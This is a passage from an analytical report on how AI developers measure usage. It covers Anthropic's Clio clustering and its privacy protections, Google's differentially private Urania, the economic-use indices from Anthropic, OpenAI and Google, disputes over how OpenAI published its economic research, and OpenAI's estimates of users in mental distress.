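Next, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) reads the transcript and answers a fixed set of questions about it. Anthropic calls the answers facets. Some are categories or numbers, such as the language (here Portuguese) or how worrying the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5 (here 1). The most important facet is a free-text description of what the user wanted overall. The prompt instructs the model to write at most two sentences in English, without names, places or other proper nouns. For the baker, the answer might be "to help write a reply disputing a rent increase on commercial premises".

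An embedding model then turns this sentence into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the baker's vector is close to that of a tenant who wants a deposit back and far from that of a programmer with a broken script. Because the model embeds only the summary, the same request made in different languages should produce similar vectors.

Clio groups the vectors with *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The algorithm places *k* centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the centres barely move. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well. There can be thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps *k* secret because people running many accounts together could use it to estimate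 how much activity would escape notice.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labels each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, and writes a title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from those nearby summaries. The baker's cluster might get the title "Draft letters to landlords about rent and lease disputes".

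Thousands of titles are too many to read through, so Claude finally arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40, proposes broader headings for each neighbourhood, removes duplicate headings, assigns every cluster to the best remaining heading, and renames the headings to fit their contents. It repeats this until only a few headings remain at the top. In a hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 100 headings in the middle and 10 at the top, the baker's cluster might sit under "Write legal and business letters", which might itself sit under "Help with writing". An analyst could see how many conversations the cluster contains and what share of them are in Portuguese, but could not open the baker's conversation.

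Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each. A developer could therefore hardly object to the computing cost if a regulator asked for such an analysis. It could more reasonably object to the staff time, because people have to design the questions and check the results before anyone outside the company sees them.

### The privacy layers

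Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The first is the instruction to leave personal details out of the summary. The second is that Clio discards any cluster without enough conversations from enough different accounts, so one very active user cannot fill a cluster alone. Tamkin and colleagues do not give either minimum. The third is the same instruction, repeated when Claude writes the cluster's label. In the fourth, another copy of Claude audits every title and description, and Clio removes any that are too specific.

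The auditor scores text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 2 means the text could identify a particular organisation or community, and 3 means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. A description of a bakery's rent dispute that names the town would probably score no higher than 2, while "Draft letters to landlords" would score 5.

In Anthropic's test, about 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the summary step, the share was about 1.5%, and no cluster description scored below 4. (The paper gives the sample size as 5,000 conversations in the text and 25,000 in a table.) The auditor correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained fictional private details that the researchers had inserted. These are good results, but the auditor was both the tool for measuring leaks and the final safeguard against them. Any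 kind of private detail it tends to miss would get through without being counted.

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders test the protections. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from cluster descriptions the company was about to release. The team could not identify anyone, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, note that other researchers have published privacy attacks on systems like Clio.

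### How accurate the clusters are

Because nobody knows the true mix of topics on Claude.ai, Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 conversations written by Claude on 20 known topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. The researchers blame part of the drop on Claude's reluctance to write or discuss such material, and part on overlap between the topics.

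The test was easier than a reader might assume from the 94% result, because the researchers gave Clio the 20 correct headings and it only had to sort its own small clusters under them. When Clio also had to create the headings, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under headings for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

Anthropic's staff also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and found that on average about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The summaries most often went wrong in long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some of the user's requests.

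### Misuse that single conversations do not reveal

Anthropic's safety staff use another version of Clio. It has no minimum cluster size and no final audit, and a small number of authorised employees can trace its results back to accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that the company keeps the two versions separate.

In September 2024, the safety version of Clio found a large cluster of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless by itself, but the accounts belonged to an automated network producing spam, which Anthropic banned. Clio also found accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings, it can group requests that a search for identical wording would miss. Employees investigated the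 accounts before banning them, and Anthropic did not let Clio ban anyone automatically.

Anthropic also used Clio when it did not know what to look for. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and then clustered conversations in which Claude had done so. Before the US election, it looked through clusters about politics. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

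Clio can also find mistakes in the classifiers that look for rule-breaking. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was in a sample of 500,000, and the researchers compared the average score of each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with security questions, and players of Dungeons & Dragons discussing the combat strength of monsters. The classifiers also often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. Anthropic also acknowledges this gap in *Clio* (2024), the announcement published with the paper.

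For two clusters, Tamkin and colleagues published the share of conversations that the classifiers caught, which was 60% for requests to write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content and 31% for role-play without limits on sensitive themes. These figures approximate the detection rates missing from the reports on banned accounts. They would be true detection rates only if every conversation in the cluster broke the rules, and the researchers judged that by Claude's own concern score. In a check of 200 conversations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human reviewers' judgement, which is good enough for finding weak spots but not for calculating a precise rate.

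### Outside studies in 2026 and the problem of measuring harm

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (August 2026) gives the results of a pilot in which outside researchers set the questions. Groups at Stanford and Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. The Oxford group studied how users' feelings varied with Claude's behaviour, and METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. Some clusters showed people breaking Anthropic's rules, and the company passed those clusters on to its safety staff.

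Anthropic's guidance for these researchers describes how measuring harm this way can go wrong. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and offers no option for "nothing", Claude will find a fault every time. The labels also make conversations sound worse than they are, because Clio's prompts tell Claude to slightly prefer titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. As a result, ordinary legal guidance can end up in a cluster about "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a difference in size between clusters may be due to chance.

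The 2024 accuracy figures cover only the topics of conversations, and Anthropic says that nobody should cite them in support of clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. It also estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. If the baker mentions halfway through her conversation that she has stopped sleeping and sees no way out, an analysis of users' requests would probably still put the conversation in the cluster for letters to landlords.

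Anthropic therefore strongly advises against using open-ended clusters to estimate how common a harm is. It recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure that, and using the clusters to understand what each category contains. This seems right, and it limits how regulators can use Clio. A cluster about dangerous medical advice would give a regulator good reason to ask the company for a proper count, but the regulator couldn't rely on the cluster's size to estimate how common the problem is.

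### What an outsider cannot check

Rare events are the most obvious gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harm occurs in one of every 50,000 conversations, and that Clio drops clusters of fewer than 50. A sample of one million contains about 20 cases, so the harm gets no cluster of its own. Clio may drop the cases or combine them with something else, since Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish. A sample of ten million would contain about 200 cases, enough for a cluster if their summaries are similar. At 2024 prices, this larger run would cost about $5,000. The company's choice of sample size therefore helps determine which rare harms the public can see.

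Anthropic also decides which users to include. The results published in 2024 and the 2026 pilot both left out business customers and software that uses Claude through the API. They would therefore not cover a bank's customer-service bot or a company's automated hiring system, though regulators have reason to care about such uses.

Claude is also the judge, so if it does not classify a certain kind of flattery as a fault, it may flatter users in that way and then fail to flag it in the transcripts. Using another company's model as a second judge would help, but Anthropic would have to send users' conversations to a competitor or run the competitor's model in-house.

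Outsiders can run the published method on public collections of conversations, but not on Anthropic's data. In the pilot, outside researchers controlled the questions, and they are free to publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and details that would help people break its rules. But Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, drew the samples and ran the analysis. It withheld or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mostly or entirely because they described ways around its safeguards. It also removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading clusters.

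That decision may well have been correct, but the Oxford researchers could not have checked it against the conversations. They and the other groups had tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations with more casual and creative use than Claude's data. Some questions that worked on WildChat failed on Claude's data. Anthropic's researchers handle this problem by revising their questions over several weeks. Outside groups could not do this, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

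### A mathematical guarantee and its price

Clio's privacy depends on Claude following instructions, which Anthropic can test but not prove. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative system, built by Google researchers, that comes with a proof of privacy. The system uses differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one record can affect what an organisation publishes.

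Let *x* be a set of conversations and *x′* the same set with one conversation added or removed. *M* is the analysis, which includes some deliberate randomness, and *E* is any set of possible results. The analysis is differentially private if, for every such pair and every *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails. Suppose that a report would have a 10% chance of mentioning rent disputes at bakeries if the baker's conversation were not in the data. With ε = 0.04 and δ = 0, including the conversation can multiply that chance by at most about 1.04, raising it to 10.4%. With ε = 4, the maximum multiplier is about 55, so the formula no longer rules out any probability up to 100%, though this does not mean that such a large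 change would happen.

An analyst obtains the guarantee by adding random noise. For a simple count with ε = 0.1, a standard method adds a random whole number between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time. That hardly affects a true count of 20,000, but a true count of 20 could easily be published as 0 or 45, and a reader could not tell whether the event had happened at all.

Urania also clusters vectors of summaries, but it adds noise when it places the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. It skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. For each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword totals. The model that writes the cluster's label is given only the most frequent keywords, never a conversation or a summary. The privacy guarantee holds even if a model fails to follow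 its instructions about personal details.

To measure what is lost through Urania's privacy protection, Liu and colleagues checked how many of the topics that a simplified copy of Clio found in a public dataset also appeared in Urania's results. The table's ε for clustering and keywords is the part of the privacy budget they varied. They used a further ε of 1 to count cluster sizes and another 1 to choose the keyword list.

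| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | no limit | no limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to 300 at the strongest. Between the first two private settings, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, while topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. Labels also became vaguer. For a user who asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary method produced a label about Russian language support, while Urania produced "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model acting as judge still preferred Urania's labels in 62%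 to 70% of comparisons, but the Russian example suggests that its preferences are a poor measure of label quality.

Even the "high privacy" setting has a total budget of 5, which is a weak guarantee by the formula above. Google achieved a much stronger guarantee with more data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people generated or edited images with Gemini, and kept the total budget at or below 0.04. They left out clusters of fewer than 50 conversations and warned that the noise made precise comparisons of users' wording impossible.

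The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so for somebody with 100 conversations in the data, a privacy budget of 0.04 per conversation adds up to 4. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem. The guarantee also doesn't affect which questions a company asks. Tucker-Ray and colleagues studied social media trends, marketing, education, online shopping and architecture. They had no category for abusive images, such as fake nudes of real people, so a regulator can't learn anything about these from their study.

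### Privacy against the visibility of rare harms

Both approaches deliberately hide small groups, because a small group may identify its members, but a dangerous new use of AI also begins as a small group. After the Imperial College test, Anthropic announced that it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. The higher minimum will protect people better but give outsiders fewer early signs of trouble. The safety version of Clio used inside the company drops the minimum, so a few Anthropic employees can see a rare harm first. Even they may miss a single extreme case, because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations.

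Naming the rare categories in advance is a partial remedy. *SHIP*, a system by researchers at Google and the University of Virginia, first derives categories from the data, then has a model propose others that are likely to exist but fell below the privacy threshold. Chen and colleagues found that its answers to factual questions about a set of conversations were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the best earlier private method. It helps with harms that a model can guess, but not with the unexpected ones that Clio was designed to find.

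Once somebody has named a harm, privacy is a smaller obstacle to counting it than it seems. The noise added to protect privacy has a fixed size, so its effect depends on the number of cases, not their share of all use. A harm that occurs once in 50,000 conversations produces about 20 cases in a sample of a million, and noise of up to 30 makes that figure useless. In 200 million conversations it produces about 4,000 cases, and the same noise changes the total by less than 1%. A developer could publish that total without exposing anyone, but it would be useful only if the developer's classifier was accurate enough. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless conversations would add about 200,000 false cases to the 4,000 real ones.

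## Economic-use indices from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Developers also use classifiers to count the work people do with AI, a less awkward subject for them than harm. Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, OpenAI publishes OpenAI Signals, and in July 2026 Google released the first edition of a series called ATLAS.

### From a conversation to a statistic

Suppose an accountant uploads a client's bank statements to Claude and asks which payments matter for the client's tax return. Claude sends back a list, and the accountant copies it and closes the window.

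For Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026), Claude answers a fixed set of questions about the anonymised transcript. It matches the conversation to the most similar task in O*NET, an American database that breaks some 900 occupations down into nearly 19,000 tasks. Here, that would be something like preparing tax returns. Claude also classifies the purpose as work, coursework or personal, and the interaction as one of five types. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user sends the result back with a correction. Anthropic counts both as automation and the other three (task iteration, validation and learning) as augmentation. The accountant's conversation is directive, so it adds one to the totals for tax preparation, work and automation. Anthropic divides these totals by the number of conversations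 and publishes the shares.

Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Denmark's result is 2.1, so its share of use is about twice its share of that population.

The label describes the task, not the person, so if a hotel owner had asked about the same bank statements, that conversation would also have counted towards accounting. In Anthropic's survey, discussed below, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

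*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that labels groups of conversations instead of individual ones. A classifier first separates work from everything else. A model then summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries much as Clio does, and Google assigns the occupation, the task and the user's intent to the whole group, so the accountant's conversation never gets a label of its own. OpenAI classifies individual messages, so a long conversation counts many times. It distinguishes, for example, "asking" (seeking information) from "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something).

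### What each index covers

Anthropic has published three editions of its index in 2026. The second, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), came out in March. In mid-November, the index's web page still listed June 26 as its latest update. OpenAI's main releases this year are *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) and *From asking to doing* (2026), which added figures for individual countries.

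| Index | Sample and period | Products covered | Left out | One main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | One week in November 2025 | Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API | Claude accessed through other companies' clouds | 45% of Claude.ai conversations were automation, 52% augmentation |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 million conversations, February 5 to 12 | Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API | Claude accessed through other companies' clouds | Across all editions, 49% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude |
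| Anthropic, June 2026 | Continuous sampling, including April and May | Chat, Claude Code, the office agent Cowork, and Anthropic's own API | Claude accessed through other companies' clouds | Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output |
| OpenAI Signals, individual data | Messages from the first and second quarters of 2026 | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | The coding agent Codex, business and education accounts | People were over twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it |
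| Google ATLAS v1.0 | 14,653,926 interactions, April 6 to 19 | Gemini app, AI Mode in Search, unpaid use of the Gemini API | Content of paid API requests, enterprise products, Workspace, the coding tool Antigravity | Use in 68% of occupations, but in only 21% of tasks in the median occupation with any use |

OpenAI has a separate dataset, Enterprise Signals, on business customers by industry and business function. OpenAI acknowledges that the individual data understate total use at work because they leave these customers out. Anyone may reuse the Signals data under an open licence, according to *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic also releases data with its reports, but Google allows only a small team of its own researchers to access the final ATLAS data.

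Anthropic's series is the longest, and it shows the risk of inferring a trend from one edition. Automation on Claude.ai rose from 41% of conversations in January 2025 to about 49% in August, overtaking augmentation. Anthropic called this a notable development at the time. By November the figure had fallen to 45%, and the company wrote that the August spike had overstated how quickly automation was growing. In February 2026 augmentation gained slightly again.

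Meanwhile, coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code accounted for much of the traffic. When a programmer stops discussing code with Claude in a chat and lets Claude Code write it instead, the programmer is delegating more, but the chat figures no longer include that work.

Google summarizes its data as showing that AI use at work is broad but shallow. Use is broad in the sense that the 68% of occupations employ about 88% of American workers. But Google counts an occupation once 50 users worldwide appear in the sample, and a task once 25 do. The 21% therefore doesn't mean that workers in the median occupation do a fifth of their work with AI, or even that many of them use it at all. The median also excludes the 29% of occupations in which no task reached 25 users, and would be lower if they were included. A larger sample would raise the median, because a task currently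 has to appear in about one of every 590,000 interactions to count.

Google's two-week sample also included the American tax deadline of April 15. Iscenko and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the figures for accountants and similar occupations. Anthropic, which samples continuously, found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on Claude on April 14 as on an average day in May.

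### Why Google finds less automation than Anthropic

Google classifies less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as analysis and design, as attempts to automate a task. For routine cognitive work, the share is more than a quarter. If it is not much more than a quarter, weighting the two shares by the volume of each kind of work gives an overall share of perhaps 14% at most. Anthropic's figure for Claude.ai is 45%.

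The companies have different users. Work accounts for 13.5% of conversations in the Gemini app and AI Mode, compared with about 46% on Claude.ai in February (the share left after personal use and coursework). Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations, and professional software developers may well be more willing to hand over a whole task. But the mix of routine and non-routine work cannot explain the gap, because Google's rate would still be little more than a quarter if every Gemini conversation were about routine cognitive work.

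Differences between products probably explain little of the gap between the two companies' automation figures. ATLAS leaves out the content of paid API requests, where a company would put an automated process, but Anthropic's 45% leaves out the API as well. ATLAS also includes unpaid API use, which probably supplied most of its data on work, since about 10 million of the 14.65 million interactions came from the chat products and only 13.5% of those concerned work. At Anthropic, API traffic was more automated than chat in November. If the same is true of Google's free API, the mix of products should have raised Google's figure above Anthropic's figure for chat. Free API users may be developers trying things out, though, rather than businesses running a finished system.

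The definitions differ a great deal because Anthropic looks at how much the user took part in the conversation, while Google compares what the user asked for with the whole task. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop, which it counts as automation, is a user who has Claude edit an email and then make it more casual. Google puts editing a document that a person has written under "review and refinement", which it treats as collaboration. Anthropic would also count the accountant's request as automation, under "directive", since Claude did everything the accountant asked. If the occupational task is preparing the tax return, Google counts checking particular transactions as "partial drafting", a form of collaboration, because somebody still has to complete the return.

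The classifiers may widen the gap further, because Google gives one label to a group of conversations. In a hypothetical case where 30% of users in every group want full automation and 70% want a draft, a model that picks the most common intent would label every group as drafting, and the measured share of automation would be zero. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that their groups can contain several intents and call the approach preliminary.

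Google and Anthropic could separate these causes without much work. Each could run its classifier on the same public conversations, such as those in WildChat, using both sets of definitions. Any difference that remained under the same definitions would come from the labelling models. Google could also label a sample of its conversations one by one and compare the results with its group labels. To measure the effect of differences in users and products, the companies would have to compare only chat conversations about the same tasks. Until someone runs these tests, the most likely explanation is that definitions and group labels account for most of the gap, since the two companies put Anthropic's own textbook example of automation in opposite categories. A regulator should not write either company's percentage into a rule.

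### What the companies admit they cannot see

Anthropic opened its June report by acknowledging that "chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people are using AI". In Claude Code and Cowork, Claude can work alone for hours, but counting sessions gives such a job the same weight as a request for a recipe. The API data instead overcount coding jobs, because Claude Code splits each job into many smaller API calls, which Anthropic's classifier labels as separate tasks.

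Anthropic responded by classifying what Claude produces, such as a report, a script or an explanation, and by rating Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaged over all conversations, autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About a third of the difference came from people using Claude Code for other kinds of output, and the rest came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. The median blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users choose more capable models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations with Sonnet alone. The comparison between Anthropic's products is better evidence about delegation than the one between Google and Anthropic, because one company rated all the conversations on the same scale. It also suggests that a developer can change how much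 people delegate by changing the software around the model.

Since April 2026 Anthropic has also surveyed its users. It linked about 9,700 people's answers to a sample of up to 20 sessions per person, excluding anyone with fewer than five. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. OpenAI infers gender from first names and finds that over half of the users it can classify have typically feminine names, another sign of how different the companies' users are. Anthropic says its survey does not represent the general population.

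Over a third of the respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. But the survey probably under-represents people whom AI had put out of work, or who had tried delegating and given up, because they would rarely have had five sessions in the sample period. Anthropic also cannot rule out that enthusiasm leads people to delegate, rather than delegation making them enthusiastic, though the result held after it accounted for how long people had used Claude.

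### Incentives and the dispute at OpenAI

All three companies chose to measure AI mainly as an economic tool. There are good reasons to do this, since official statistics provide ready-made categories and governments want to know about jobs. Economic use is also the subject that makes a developer's product look most useful. More than 86% of the conversations in Google's chat products take place outside work. Google covers these conversations but presents them mainly as activities in which people save time. It calculates that the time Americans save could be worth about $100 billion a year, assuming that each user saves 30 minutes a week, but ATLAS does not measure whether users save any time. None of the three indices has a category for advice that hurt the user.

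The companies also frame the effects on jobs in ways that suit them. Google writes that it found no evidence in ATLAS that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale, but two weeks of data without the content of paid API requests or enterprise products could hardly have contained such evidence. Google adds that the results are early and that ATLAS cannot show whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring. OpenAI announced "a clear shift" from asking to doing, but the figure it gave compares people at work with people outside work in the same period, so it does not show a change over time.

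Anthropic leans the other way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned repeatedly that AI could automate much white-collar work, and such warnings also advertise the product. In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Anthropic's economists expect worse wages and job prospects for knowledge workers only if growth is faster than anything in economic history. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, but also that the company produces more code per person and more sales per representative. The correction of the August spike is more reassuring, because the company had no obvious commercial reason to tone down its own finding.

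The most direct evidence of pressure on such research concerns OpenAI. In December 2025 WIRED reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing negative economic findings and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarised WIRED's report, the economist Tom Cunningham left in September after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message he described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds, also from WIRED, that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, a former political adviser known for damage control.

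OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's analysis also covered possible disruption. After Cunningham's departure, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that as a company that puts AI into the world it was "expected to take agency for the outcomes". One can read this as a call to work on solutions as well as problems, though an economist with an unwelcome result could also read it as a condition for publishing.

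Much of WIRED's account rests on anonymous sources, and neither summary identifies a particular study that OpenAI blocked. Tom Cunningham's staff profile at METR, the evaluator where he now works, confirms his former role and that he co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT. The Signals dataset still lists him as an author. The dispute is a reason to ask what the team found and did not publish, though not a reason to think that the published numbers are false. *The "How" and "Why"*, a later piece by OpenAI's economists, explains how they choose their topics, which include layoffs. It doesn't answer the complaint, which was about publication. Moving the team out of the department responsible for political affairs would help, as would announcing studies before the results are known.

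### What a regulator can learn about risk

An index can show where people are beginning to hand decisions to AI, often before anyone complains. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of Anthropic's API traffic devoted to automated trading and market operations at least doubled. The programs behind this traffic monitor markets or positions and propose specific investments. This gives financial supervisors a good reason to ask banks and brokers whether they run such programs and who checks the proposals. Sales outreach, including drafting unsolicited emails, grew as fast, which may interest consumer protection agencies.

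Google's data also hint at dependence on AI for advice. Nearly half of conversations on medical, legal, financial and government matters take place outside normal office hours, when professionals are unavailable. Google presents this as a benefit, and for many people it must be one. A health regulator would also want to know how often the answers were wrong, but Google did not study the quality of the advice. Iscenko and colleagues point out that a completed conversation does not show that the user achieved anything.

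Shares without totals can also mislead. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, partly because of school holidays and partly because new, more casual users signed up. If total conversations grew by about 60% over those months, the number of coursework conversations stayed the same, and an education ministry would be wrong to take the lower share as a sign that pupils were relying less on AI.

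The same fall could occur if students switched to ChatGPT. Nobody can check this by adding up the three indices, because they count different units and sort them differently. A supervisor therefore can't tell from the indices whether most firms in an industry depend on the same model.

Job displacement is even harder to measure from usage data. An employer who replaces ten clerks with an automated process may produce similar API traffic to one who gives ten clerks a better tool, and the job losses would appear in payroll records instead. Even the effect on skills is hard to measure from within the product. In Anthropic's survey, 68% of respondents said they were learning more with AI, but the company notes that these self-assessments do not rule out that skills are eroding.

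### Official surveys and proposals to collect developers' data

Government statisticians survey firms across the whole economy rather than studying one company's customers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) uses a nationally representative survey of businesses that runs every two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses a supplement to the same survey, in which the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment. Most of these firms (57%) used AI in no more than three business functions.

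The Census Bureau's 32% and Google's statement that AI use spans occupations with 88% of American employment can both be correct. Google includes every cashier in the country once enough users anywhere have asked Gemini about a cashier's tasks, while the Census Bureau asks whether the cashier's employer uses AI. The Census figure is better for a minister who wants to know how far AI has spread among businesses, though it probably misses employees who use a private account without telling anyone, and whose use does appear in the developers' logs.

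Official figures have breaks too. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that used AI only for advertising could have answered no in October and yes in December without changing how it used AI. But the public can see the wording of both questions and allow for the change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* describes consistent definitions over time as perhaps the most important reason to invest in federal surveys. It proposes adding questions on AI to a long-running study that follows the same young people for decades, before a new round begins in 2027.

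Firms have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. Slightly more than a fifth of those surveyed in late 2025 planned to be using AI six months later, and by spring 2026 about 21% were, according to TechInformed's account of a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. A survey can therefore give regulators some advance warning, which no index of past conversations provides.

In March 2026 nine US senators from both parties asked the Labor Department and the statistical agencies to collect more data on AI and jobs, as Government Executive (2026) reported. Two bills then proposed different ways to get it. The AI DATA Act, which Senator Kelly's office (2026) summarised in June, would strengthen existing government surveys, including the survey of job openings and labour turnover. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4476* (2026), introduced by Mark Warner and Ted Budd on April 30, would instead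 collect data from the developers and users of AI. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), this would be aggregated data on the tasks people use AI for, where those people are, and how their use is changing.

This second bill comes close to making the economic-use index an official statistic, but participation would be voluntary. Agencies could not draw an "adverse inference" from a company's decision not to take part, according to FedScoop. The companies most likely to take part already publish such figures, so the Labor Department's database could simply repeat what is already public. It would still be an improvement if the department required totals as well as shares and a single definition of automation. To study displacement, the department would also have to match developers' data on AI use by employer with the government's payroll records, since neither side has both.

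## OpenAI's estimates of users in mental distress

The economic indices have no category for users in crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post mainly about improvements to the model, estimated how many such users ChatGPT has. It was published on October 27, 2025, and contained OpenAI's first estimates of this kind, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025). The table converts the estimates to numbers of people using ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* also did.

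| What the conversations show | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

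Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* added the three groups together to get nearly three million people. OpenAI noted that some users belong to more than one group, so this total counts some people more than once. If the groups overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 1.2 million.

The estimate of 1.2 million users showing signs of suicide risk covers a single week and counts only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who only hinted. At that weekly rate, the total for a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people showed these signs every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI did not publish a figure for any longer period.

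### How OpenAI made the estimates

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of each kind of distress and good and bad responses to it. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, obligations or well-being. External mental health experts reviewed the definitions. An automated system then flagged conversations that seemed to fit them. OpenAI does not describe this system, say how many conversations it examined, or explain how the company calculated the share of users from flagged messages.

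More than 170 clinicians contributed to the project, but their published ratings cover ChatGPT's answers, not its users' mental state. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated over 1,800 answers and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Raters choosing at random between desirable and undesirable would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI published no agreement rate for whether a user was in crisis, which is probably no easier to judge from a transcript.

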